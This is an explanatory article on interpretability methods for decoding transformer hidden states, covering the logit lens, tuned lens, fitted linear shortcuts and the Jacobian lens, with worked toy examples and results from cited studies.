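# Reading the intermediate states of transformers without direct vocabulary projection

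## What does reading a hidden state through the output vocabulary assume?

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers called vectors, change them step by step, and convert the result into a prediction of what comes next. Researchers call the intermediate vectors hidden states, or activations. Each has hundreds or thousands of numbers, with no labels to show what they represent. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, look for ways to find out what a hidden state holds. A common approach is to convert it into words partway through the computation, as though the model had stopped there. The simplest such method, the logit lens, reuses the model's own output step. It works well near the end of a model but often produces nonsense near the beginning, and most of the alternatives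 exist because of this problem.

### From text to prediction

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, and a stack of layers then modifies the vector at every position. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

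The layers do not replace the vector; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the result as a residual stream: a running sum, at each position, of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its own output back in. The hidden state h_ℓ is the value of the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ, so that

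h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of layer ℓ).

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the states there, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. In "The capital of France is", for example, a head can move information from the position of "France" to the position of "is".

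After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token. The dot product of a row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

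### The logit lens

The logit lens applies this last step to a hidden state from any layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The model computes its real output with the same expression, but only after the remaining layers have added their outputs to h_ℓ. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those remaining contributions to zero. The logit lens needs no training or data, only the model's weights.

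The method, known as the logit lens, dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous researcher tried it on GPT-2 and found that the decoded distributions converged fairly steadily on the model's final prediction from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues report that it does not reliably produce plausible predictions for other openly released language models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. For one prompt on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer in the computation.

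### Three assumptions in one formula

Reading a hidden state through the output vocabulary relies on three assumptions, which can fail separately: that an intermediate layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, that the information worth reading in the state is the next token, and that a single vocabulary token can name that information.

Training fits W_U only to final-layer vectors, so applying it at layer 10 assumes that both layers use the same coordinates, with the direction that represents "Paris" at the end of the model already representing "Paris" at layer 10. The additive structure gives some reason to expect this, since whatever a layer adds stays in the same direction until another layer removes it. But Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large hidden states, the embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which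 leaves most of the space free for layers to pass information to one another. Information stored in those other dimensions would barely affect scores computed with W_U.

Measurements in Pythia 12B, an open model built for research, also support this. Belrose and colleagues compared how its hidden-state values vary together at different layers. Two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those removed, the patterns become gradually less similar as the distance between layers grows. More generally, the pattern often changes sharply at the final layer, the only layer W_U fits. Zeroing the remaining layers creates another problem. If their outputs are not zero on average, the logit lens leaves out a constant offset that the model's final step relies on.

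The resulting error is systematic. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability over many texts as the model's real output does. For the logit lens on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the two average distributions diverged by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the real outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B diverge by 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. A token that ranks high in a middle-layer reading may therefore rank high there for almost any text.

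Even with perfectly matched coordinates, the next token may be the wrong thing to look for. Attention heads at later positions use information from a hidden state, as does the prediction at its own position. In "The capital of France is", a perfect next-token reading at "France" would return "is", but the rest of the sentence depends on what the state holds about France. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions other information that earlier work had found in hidden states, including the current word's part of speech and the length of a line of text in characters. Even when the logit lens returns something readable, it is not always a next-token guess. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. Such a reading describes where the computation started, but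 is easy to mistake for what the model would have answered had it stopped at that layer.

The readout is limited to single tokens because W_U has one row for each vocabulary entry and no other rows. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If a lens shows only "photo", nobody can tell whether the state is about photoperiodism, photography or photons. The survey makes this point about the Jacobian lens, a newer method, but it holds for any readout that ends in W_U. Relations between things are even harder to read, since a ranked list headed by "dog", "man" and "bite" fits a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog equally well.

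At the last layer, all three assumptions hold more or less by construction. Training fitted W_U to the vectors at this layer, and the model uses them to predict a single next token. At earlier layers, the logit lens skips more of the network, the coordinates can differ more from those of the last layer, and more of the content is there for later layers and positions to use. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the residual stream at the very start encodes little more than which token is at that position.

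This makes a bad reading from an early layer hard to interpret. The state may hold the answer in other coordinates, something that is not a prediction, something no single token can express, or nothing of interest yet. The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases. A method that gets sensible words out of an early layer must have corrected for at least one failed assumption, unless the words came from somewhere other than the state.

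### The tuned lens

The best-known repair is the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues. It inserts a trained matrix A_ℓ and a trained offset b_ℓ, different for each layer, before the model's own output step:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q. This divergence is the sum over all tokens v of p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training needs no labels and does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. Each matrix starts as the identity, which makes the untrained tuned lens a logit lens, and training takes 250 steps. The trained lens has much lower bias than the logit lens and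 predicts better across the models tested, including those on which the logit lens fails.

A trained decoder could score well by using patterns in the hidden state that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changes the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens draws on information the model uses. It does not show that the lens's output describes the state fully, because the test only examines directions that affect the lens and would miss any content the lens leaves out.

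The tuned lens relaxes only the assumption about coordinates. It still returns single tokens, and it turns the next-token assumption into a training objective, so an ideal tuned lens would return the model's final output at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues report that it tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step. In practice, its readings can still differ from the output in informative ways. When Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models a classification task with deliberately wrong worked examples in the prompt, the answers read from an early layer were more accurate than the models' final answers, which had fallen to chance.

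### What the alternatives change

Several other methods keep the same final step. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) gives one general form for the linear lenses that reuse the model's frozen output step, softmax(W_U norm(M h + b)). The logit lens is the case where M is the identity and b is zero. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) proposes linear shortcuts, which fit M by regression to predict a later layer's state. The Jacobian lens sets M to the average effect that a small change in the state has on final-layer states, at the same position and at later ones. Lenses for single attention heads decode one head's output before that output joins the rest of the stream.

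All of these methods still end with the unembedding matrix and return a ranking of single tokens. Linear shortcuts relax only the assumption about coordinates. The Jacobian lens goes somewhat further because it counts effects on later tokens as well as the next one. An attention-head lens mainly changes which vector is studied.

Other methods produce running text, and most of them depend on patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a state from another run. Suppose the state after layer 10 is (2, −1) in the source run and (0, 3) at the chosen position in the target run. Patching overwrites (0, 3) with (2, −1), and layer 11 onwards computes from the new values. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) inserts a state into a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and lets the model continue writing. If the state goes into the same layer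 it came from, it is already in roughly the coordinates that the remaining layers normally receive, so no translation matrix is necessary. Decoders such as Future Lens try to recover several future tokens from one state. Trained describers, or activation verbalizers, are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about a hidden state.

Free text isn't limited to a single token, but the language model that generates it can add material of its own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information to the state. The usual worry with a vocabulary lens is that it misses content in the state, but these methods can also produce content that was never there.

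They also show that the vocabulary lenses are a special case of their own framework, in which the patch goes straight into the last layer. (Their "tuned lens" baseline, confusingly, is an affine map fitted by regression on hidden states, not the KL-trained lens described above.)

Yom Din and colleagues define two measures that recur in comparisons between these methods. Precision@1 is the share of cases in which the decoder's top token is also the model's top output token, so agreement on 30 of 100 prompts gives 0.30. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's real output assigns to the decoder's top token, and lower is better. If that token is "London" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.25, the surprisal is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Precision@1 counts all misses equally, but surprisal is lower for near misses: a token with probability 0.001 would have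 a surprisal of about 6.9.

Both measures treat the model's final output as the correct answer, so they assume that a hidden state is an early prediction of the next token. A decoder that correctly reported an intermediate step, such as "France" on the way to "Paris", would score as badly as one that output an equally improbable random word. High scores are therefore reasonable evidence that a method recovers predictions early, but weak evidence about anything else the state contains.

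## Can a fitted linear map stand in for the skipped layers?

Where the logit lens skips the remaining layers, a linear shortcut replaces them with a single matrix, chosen so that its output resembles what they would have produced. To build one from layer ℓ to a later layer m, Yom Din and colleagues run many sentences through a model and record the hidden states at both layers for one random position in each sentence. They then find the matrix A that minimises the total squared error

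Σ_s ‖A h_ℓ(s) − h_m(s)‖²,

where s runs over the sentences. This is ordinary linear regression. If the columns of H are the earlier states and the columns of Z are the later ones, the solution is A = Z Hᵀ(H Hᵀ)⁻¹, provided the inverse exists. To read a new state as a prediction, one takes m to be the last layer, multiplies the state by A and applies the model's usual output step.

For the largest GPT-2, A is a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix with 2.56 million entries. Yom Din and colleagues fitted it on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 3,000 others. The same matrix applies to every token in every text, and its only input is the state at one position. Attention heads in the skipped layers may bring in information from earlier positions, and the matrix can only estimate that contribution from what the state already contains.

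Fitting a regression takes much less computation than training a tuned lens, but squared error penalises mistakes of the same size equally, whether they lie in a direction that barely affects the output or in one that determines the top token.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a toy example without normalisation, hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens. The unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0) for "Paris" and the row (0, 1) for "London", so the two coordinates of a final state are the scores for Paris and London. Suppose the later layers rotate every vector a quarter turn clockwise, sending (x, y) to (y, −x), and the state at a middle layer is (1, 3).

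The logit lens scores this state as it is. Paris gets 1 and London gets 3, so softmax gives London a probability of about 0.88. The model's later layers rotate the state to (3, −1), which gives Paris a probability of about 0.98.

To fit a shortcut, we record what happens to two other states: (1, 0) becomes (0, −1), and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). Only one matrix fits both pairs exactly:

A = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ],

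with the semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying (1, 3) by A gives (0·1 + 1·3, −1·1 + 0·3) = (3, −1), so the shortcut names Paris. Its surprisal is about 0.02, against 4.0 for the logit lens. The middle-layer state already contained the answer, but in different coordinates from the ones W_U expects.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports something similar in real models. It studies vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. Vectors for early layers decoded to random tokens when read directly, but to task-related tokens after a rotation.

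Rotation alone is a poor substitute for real layers, though. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) cut a quarter of Llama 3 8B and tried several kinds of matrix in the gap. The intact model had a perplexity of 3.1, where lower means better text prediction. Perplexity was 21 with an unrestricted matrix, 89 with one that could only rescale each coordinate, and 701 with one that could only rotate or reflect. Their matrix acts on the output of one MLP rather than the whole residual stream, so the comparison with shortcuts is indirect, but it suggests that getting the scale right matters more than the toy example implies.

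### Results on GPT-2 and BERT

For a jump to the last layer, the baseline is the identity map, or logit lens. On the 48-layer GPT-2, the linear shortcut has higher Precision@1 and lower surprisal than this baseline at every layer, and its lead in Precision@1 exceeds 20 percentage points at layers up to 44. In the early layers, the shortcut's top token matches the model's in 28% to 45% of cases and is among the model's ten most likely tokens in 62% to 82%.

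BERT is a 24-layer model trained to fill in hidden words rather than to continue a text, so Yom Din and colleagues read the state at the hidden word's position. The identity map scores close to zero in the first ten layers, even when any of the model's top ten tokens counts as a match. The shortcut scores between 8% and 52% in those layers, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's top tokens count as a match. Its Precision@1 is above 25% from layer 3 onward, and at most layers it is more than 17 points higher than the identity map's.

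In one BERT example, the input is "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a missing word, and the model's final predictions are months. At layer 4, the identity map returns "fellowship", "employment" and "agreement", while the shortcut returns "time", "it" and "her". By layer 12, the shortcut returns years from 2006 to 2010, while the identity map's top token is "cyclist". Precision@1 counts the years as a miss, although they show that the state already indicates a date. In a manual check of 50 sentences at 25 depths, 85.4% of the shortcut's top-five tokens were grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% for the identity map.

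The layer-4 reading also shows why scores from early layers need some caution. "Time" and "it" often follow "in" but have nothing to do with surgery. A shortcut from layer 0 of GPT-2 can only guess the next token from the current one and its position. Some of those guesses would be correct because certain word pairs are common, and this probably explains part of the success in the first few layers. The identity map is too weak a baseline to show how much.

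The gains hold across two sizes of BERT and four sizes of GPT-2, and the GPT-2 curves nearly coincide when plotted against relative depth. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted the matrices on Wikipedia and tested them on news sentences, or the reverse, Precision@1 changed by about 1% or less on BERT and fell by 5.5% and 8% on GPT-2. They also tried alternating between real layers and linear jumps in a 24-layer GPT-2, and some of these schemes beat running the same number of real layers first and then jumping to the end.

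### Stopping the computation early

A reading that matches the final answer could save the cost of the remaining layers. Early exit does this by decoding the state after each layer and stopping once the prediction looks confident. In the version Yom Din and colleagues used, the model stops when the gap between the two highest probabilities exceeds

0.9λ + 0.1 exp(−4i/N),

where λ sets how strict the rule is, i is the token's position and N is an average input length. With λ = 0.5, the required gap falls from 0.55 at the start of a text to about 0.45 further on.

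In 24-layer GPT-2, the shortcut saves about 3.3 layers when the target is to match the full model's top token 95% of the time, and the identity map saves about 1.4. In 24-layer BERT, the savings are 4.8 and 3.5 layers. Early states often allow a correct guess at the output, but even with the shortcut, GPT-2 has to run nearly 21 of its 24 layers on average to reach 95% agreement.

### Attention, feed-forward and normalisation separately

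A whole-layer shortcut does not show which part of the layer is close to linear. Yom Din and colleagues therefore fitted separate matrices for attention, for the feed-forward network (the MLP) and for layer normalisation, each predicting the component's output from its input. They then replaced one kind of component in every layer after ℓ and ran the other parts normally. For attention, the replacement is

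h → A · norm(h) + h,

followed by the real MLP. It works on each position alone, so no information moves between positions after layer ℓ.

In the 24-layer GPT-2, all three partial replacements beat the full shortcut from about layer 7 onwards, as expected, since they keep more of the original computation. Replacing attention does the least damage, even though attention is the only component that links positions. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that the early layers often give a position most of the context it needs. They also offer another explanation, that replacing the MLPs or the normalisation may corrupt the input to the remaining attention heads, adding to the damage from the replacement itself.

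The same pattern holds in newer models. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaced selected attention layers or whole blocks with fitted linear maps. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and scores 70.2 with no layers replaced.

| Part replaced | Removed with no substitute | Replaced by a linear map |
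| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 12 attention layers | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| 16 attention layers | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| 8 whole blocks | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| 12 whole blocks | 43.9 | 50.4 |

In the table's first row, removing eight attention layers barely hurts performance whether or not a linear map replaces them, so the result shows that those layers contributed little on these benchmarks. The map helps more further down the table, where it undoes part of the substantial damage caused by removing layers. In *ReplaceMe*, too, deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B without a substitute raised perplexity to 2,217, compared with 21 for the fitted matrix.

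Feed-forward networks vary more in how well a linear map fits them. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) computes the best linear fit for each one in three small 12-layer models and reports R², the share of the output's variation that the fit explains. In GPT-2, R² is 0.996 for block 2 and 0.22 for block 8. R² follows a different pattern across the blocks of a Pythia model of the same size, so depth alone does not predict which blocks are nearly linear. The fitting method also matters. On an early GPT-2 block, a linear layer trained by gradient descent reached an R² of only about 0.25, while the exact regression solution reached 0.95.

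Most recent work on fitted maps aims to make models smaller or faster rather than to read their intermediate states. It has also spread beyond text models. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) replaces runs of blocks with regression maps in transformers that make predictions from tables of data.

### Smaller matrices

Full matrices need many parameters in larger models. In Phi-3-mini, which has 32 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, one shortcut has 9.4 million entries, and a set covering every layer has over 292 million. Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, replaced each matrix with two thin ones. The first compresses the state to 1% of its width (16 numbers for GPT-2 XL, 30 for Phi-3-mini and 40 for Llama-2 7B), and the second expands it again. Including the normalisation step in front of them, the two matrices use less than 3% of the full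 matrix's parameters.

This narrow version beats the identity map through at least the first half of all three models, but it is worse than the full matrix throughout and loses to the identity map in late layers. Without the normalisation step, it collapses on GPT-2 XL. The late-layer result makes sense, because the final state is then close to the current one and a map that passes only 16 or 40 numbers cannot copy a state. Such a narrow channel also has little room for details of a particular text, so its early success mostly shows how badly the identity map does there. (Seshadri's surprisal scores the model's top token under the shortcut's distribution, the reverse of Yom Din's definition, so the two sets of values are not comparable.)

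Pettyjohn and colleagues avoid the late-layer problem by adding a low-rank correction to the identity instead of compressing the whole state. They train their maps the same way as the tuned lens and have built 482 of them for Llama-3.3-70B. On GPT-2 Small, a rank-64 correction has about a sixth of the full-rank lens's parameters. Its top token matches the full-rank lens's 88.8% of the time at the last layer, but only 56.7% at layer 0.

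They also found that cutting a trained full-rank map down to rank 64 raised its final-layer divergence from the model's output by 54%, while a map trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank result. Quite different matrices can therefore give nearly the same readings, so it is risky to treat the entries of any one of them as a description of what the skipped layers do.

### A good fit can rest on correlation alone

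Regression uses anything in the earlier state that correlates with the later one, whether or not the layers in between use it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts this as an objection to the tuned lens, whose training objective is correlational rather than causal. The objection applies at least as strongly to linear shortcuts.

Suppose a state has a coordinate a that is 1 for French text and a coordinate b that is 1 for text with accented letters, and both are otherwise 0. The later layers use only a, and give the token "le" a score of 2a. If a and b agree in every sentence used for fitting, the formulas 2a, a + b and 2b all have zero error, and a solver that penalizes large weights will choose a + b. For an English sentence with the word "café", a = 0 and b = 1, so the model gives "le" a score of 0 but the fitted map gives it 1. A test set drawn from the same kind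 of text as the training set would not reveal this mistake.

Such correlations are common inside language models. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear combination of a few heads' activations often reconstructs another head's activations in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon-3 10B and OLMo-2 7B. The fitting data also matters. When Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted their replacement matrix on ordinary web text instead of instructions and answers, average benchmark accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. The test on Wikipedia and news sentences offers only limited reassurance, since both are edited English prose and probably share many of the same correlations.

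Belrose and colleagues checked the tuned lens by removing directions from the running model, but Yom Din and colleagues did no equivalent test on their shortcuts. The compression studies put a fitted map into the model and let the remaining layers run. This is a stricter test than comparing vectors because those layers have to be able to use the map's output. Passing it still doesn't show that the map relies on the same information as the layers it replaced. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that what a lens detects can differ from what affects behaviour. When they used their trained lenses to look for toxic language in an 8-billion-parameter model, MLP outputs showed the weakest signs of toxicity, but modifying them reduced toxicity the most.

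A good fit shows that, on similar text, much of the later state can be predicted linearly from the earlier state at a single position. If the logit lens fails at the same layer, as it does in BERT's early layers, mismatched coordinates are at least part of the reason. The fit does not show that the model has settled on an answer, or that the skipped layers are linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a nearly exact linear map for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on any given input, but each map holds only for its own input, whereas a shortcut uses one matrix for all inputs.

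Testing whether the model uses b in the French example requires changing b and checking whether the score for "le" changes. The Jacobian lens builds its matrix from effects of this kind, averaged over many texts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the matrix as coming from the model's own local linearisation rather than from a fit to a decoding objective.

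## How does the Jacobian lens turn a hidden state into words?

A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens uses these tables to estimate which words a hidden state tends to make a model produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduced the lens. Like a linear shortcut, it replaces all the layers after ℓ with one matrix, but the matrix comes from derivatives of the running model instead of a regression.

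### Slopes between two positions

Let h_(ℓ,t) be the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, with d numbers, and let h_(final,t′) be the last layer's state at position t′, which is either t or a later position. Earlier positions are irrelevant because attention only looks backwards. The Jacobian

∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes when coordinate j of the earlier state changes and everything else at layer ℓ stays fixed. If that entry is 0.5, raising coordinate j by 0.01 raises coordinate i by about 0.005.

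When t′ = t, the final state equals the current state plus whatever the later layers add. The Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix plus the derivatives of those additions with respect to the current state. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix. When t′ is later than t, there is no identity term, and the state at t can affect the final state at t′ only through attention heads.

The identity term is large. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of fitted matrices with notes, compares matrices from different stages of one model's training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Matrix rows from the untrained model had a similarity of 0.509 to those from the fully trained one, but only 0.008 once the identity was subtracted. So the logit lens already contains a good part of the Jacobian lens. This fits with what Gurnee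 and colleagues found in Claude, where the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and the logit lens recovers much of the same structure in earlier layers, but less reliably.

### Why the method averages

A Jacobian from a single text mixes what a state generally does with what it happens to do there. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general part, so they average over source positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

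J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) ].

Suppose a direction in the hidden state raises the score of "dog" by 1 in each of 100 texts. In each text it also raises one other token by 3, a different one each time, such as "leash" in a text about walks or "vet" in a text about illness. The Jacobian for any single text ranks that other token above "dog". Averaged over all 100 texts, the increase is 1 for "dog" and 0.03 for each of the other tokens.

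Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving content verbalizable, meaning that the model could say it if the occasion arose, whether or not it does in the current text. The drawback of averaging is that J_ℓ may not describe any particular text well. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared individual Jacobians with their mean in four open models. They found that the mean's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, can be far from those of the individual matrices.

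### Regression and derivatives on the same data

The French example from the discussion of linear shortcuts shows how fitting a matrix by regression differs from averaging Jacobians. In that example, a stands for French text and b for accented letters. The later layers give "le" a score of 2a, but the regression gives a + b, because a and b always agree in the fitting data. The derivative of 2a is 2 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b in every text, so the average Jacobian is (2, 0).

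| Text | a | b | Model's score for "le" | Regression | Average Jacobian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, in the fitting data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English, in the fitting data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English with "café", new | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The derivative gets the last row right without ever having seen such a text, because it asks what would happen if b changed alone.

This example depends on the correlation being perfect. Add a few English sentences with accented letters to the fitting data, and an exact regression also finds 2a. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove a more general result. If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the average Jacobian of a smooth function f would equal its regression slope:

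E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹.

The proof uses integration by parts, which turns the average slope into −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s is the gradient of the log probability density. For a Gaussian, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the result follows. The theorem does not apply to the French example, because a and b never vary separately there, so Σ has no inverse.

Real hidden states are also far from Gaussian, as Ostrow and colleagues object, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The proof also treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but in a transformer, attention brings in information from earlier positions too. The regression coefficients include any effect of that information that the hidden state can predict, while the derivative holds the other positions fixed.

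Derivatives can also miss a large effect when the curve is flat at the points where they are taken. Suppose the later layers turn a into a score through a steep S-shaped curve, 2/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))). Going from English (a = 0) to French (a = 1) raises the score from about 0.01 to 1.99, but the slope at both points is only about 0.13. The average Jacobian therefore misses most of an effect that regression on a would have found. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both errors are larger in earlier layers, and they offer this as one reason why early readings fail.

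### From the matrix to a list of words

To read a state, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

and sorts the vocabulary by the result. J_ℓ describes the effects of small changes, but here it multiplies the whole state, as if the entire vector were one small change. Like the logit lens, the formula also leaves out the constant offset that the tuned lens supplies.

Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of the state with that token's row of W_U J_ℓ. These rows are called J-lens vectors, and there is one for each token at each layer. In the earlier toy model, whose later layers rotate (x, y) to (y, −x), every Jacobian is that rotation, so the Jacobian lens and the linear shortcut are the same. The J-lens vector for "Paris" is (0, 1) and the one for "London" is (−1, 0). The state (1, 3) therefore gives "Paris" a score of 3 and "London" a score of −1.

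On real prompts, the lists contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the request "Count to five and introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lens switched to showing the next token. In an example from the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper, the lens returns "nose" at the "^" in the middle of a face drawn in keyboard characters.

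The top entries of a ranked list tend to be near-duplicates, because related tokens have similar vectors. Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.96, 0.28) for "dogs" and (0, 1) for "red", and the state is (3, 2). The scores are 3, 3.44 and 2, so the top two entries are "dogs" and "dog". Alternatively, we can look for a few J-lens vectors that add up to the state, with no negative weights. Here 3.125 times "dogs" plus 1.125 times "red" equals the state exactly, while "dogs" and "dog" can't produce it without a negative weight. The answer is not unique, since 3 times "dog" plus 2 times "red" also equals the state.

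Gurnee and colleagues use this sparse decomposition to list the concepts in a state. A vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so without a limit on the number of vectors there would be many ways to build any state. They usually allow at most 25, which is about how many they found to be meaningfully active at once. They call the set of points that such combinations can reach the J-space. The part of a state in the J-space typically accounts for a small share of the variance in activations, and never more than 10%. This method therefore leaves most of a hidden state unread, although the next section's experiments suggest that the small readable part matters a good deal for what the model says.

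### What the released code computes, and what it costs

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, finds the derivatives of one output number with respect to all earlier values in a single backward pass. A matrix with d rows therefore needs d backward passes per prompt. With d = 4,096, as in Olmo 3 7B, 1,000 prompts would require about four million passes, though software can run many of them in batches. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method, explains that each pass goes through all the intermediate layers, so it produces one row of each layer's matrix.

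The published formula averages over later positions, but the code sums over them. Each backward pass starts from coordinate i of the final state at all valid positions at once, so it returns a sum over those positions. The *jacobian-lens* documentation confirms that the code sums over target positions and then averages over source positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* follows the same convention.

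For prompts of equal length, this sum is a constant multiple of the average over all pairs of positions. The normalisation step removes the constant, so both versions give the same word lists. A third possible version, which first averages the effects of each source position separately, could give different lists. It would give a state's effect on its own position a weight of 1/100 when there are 100 target positions and 1/10 when there are 10, whereas the sum always gives it a weight of 1.

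Other details are easier to get wrong. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describe four incorrect attempts that all gave plausible numbers. One mistake, taking the state that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it, still produced a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published one. According to the notes, the target is the second-to-last layer, and the fit skips the first 4 positions of each prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* skips the first 16, because the first positions attract unusual amounts of attention.

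Anthropic's lenses are fitted on sequences of 128 tokens, and about 100 sequences are enough for a usable lens, according to the documentation. Two lenses fitted to the Olmo model on separate samples of only 25 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Fitting is still slow on ordinary hardware. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, reports about 11 hours on a laptop for 100 prompts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. A linear shortcut needs only forward passes. Once the lens is fitted, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication, and fitted matrices for several open models are available for download.

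*J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2. Its author checked that replacing J with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, and that the computed slopes matched, to within about one part in a million, those measured by perturbing the network. These checks make a basic coding error unlikely, but they would not detect a difference in conventions of the kind described above. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the Claude models in the original paper.

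### Earlier maps made from Jacobians

In work that Gurnee and colleagues cite as a predecessor, Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians to build a linear map for one relation at a time. Their map for "plays instrument" takes the model's representation of "Miles Davis" and produces "trumpet". A researcher has to choose the relation in advance. The Jacobian lens applies the same linear approximation to the whole path from a hidden state to the output, so researchers don't have to choose a relation, but the resulting list of words doesn't show how each word relates to the subject.

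*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a nearly exact linear map for a single input, without averaging. The idea is easiest to see in a simple network. James Golden, in a comment on the Jacobian lens, points out that if a network has no constant offsets and its only nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying its Jacobian by the input gives the exact output. For example, at the input (2, 1), the slopes of 3 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) are 3 and −3, and 3·2 − 3·1 = 3, which is the output.

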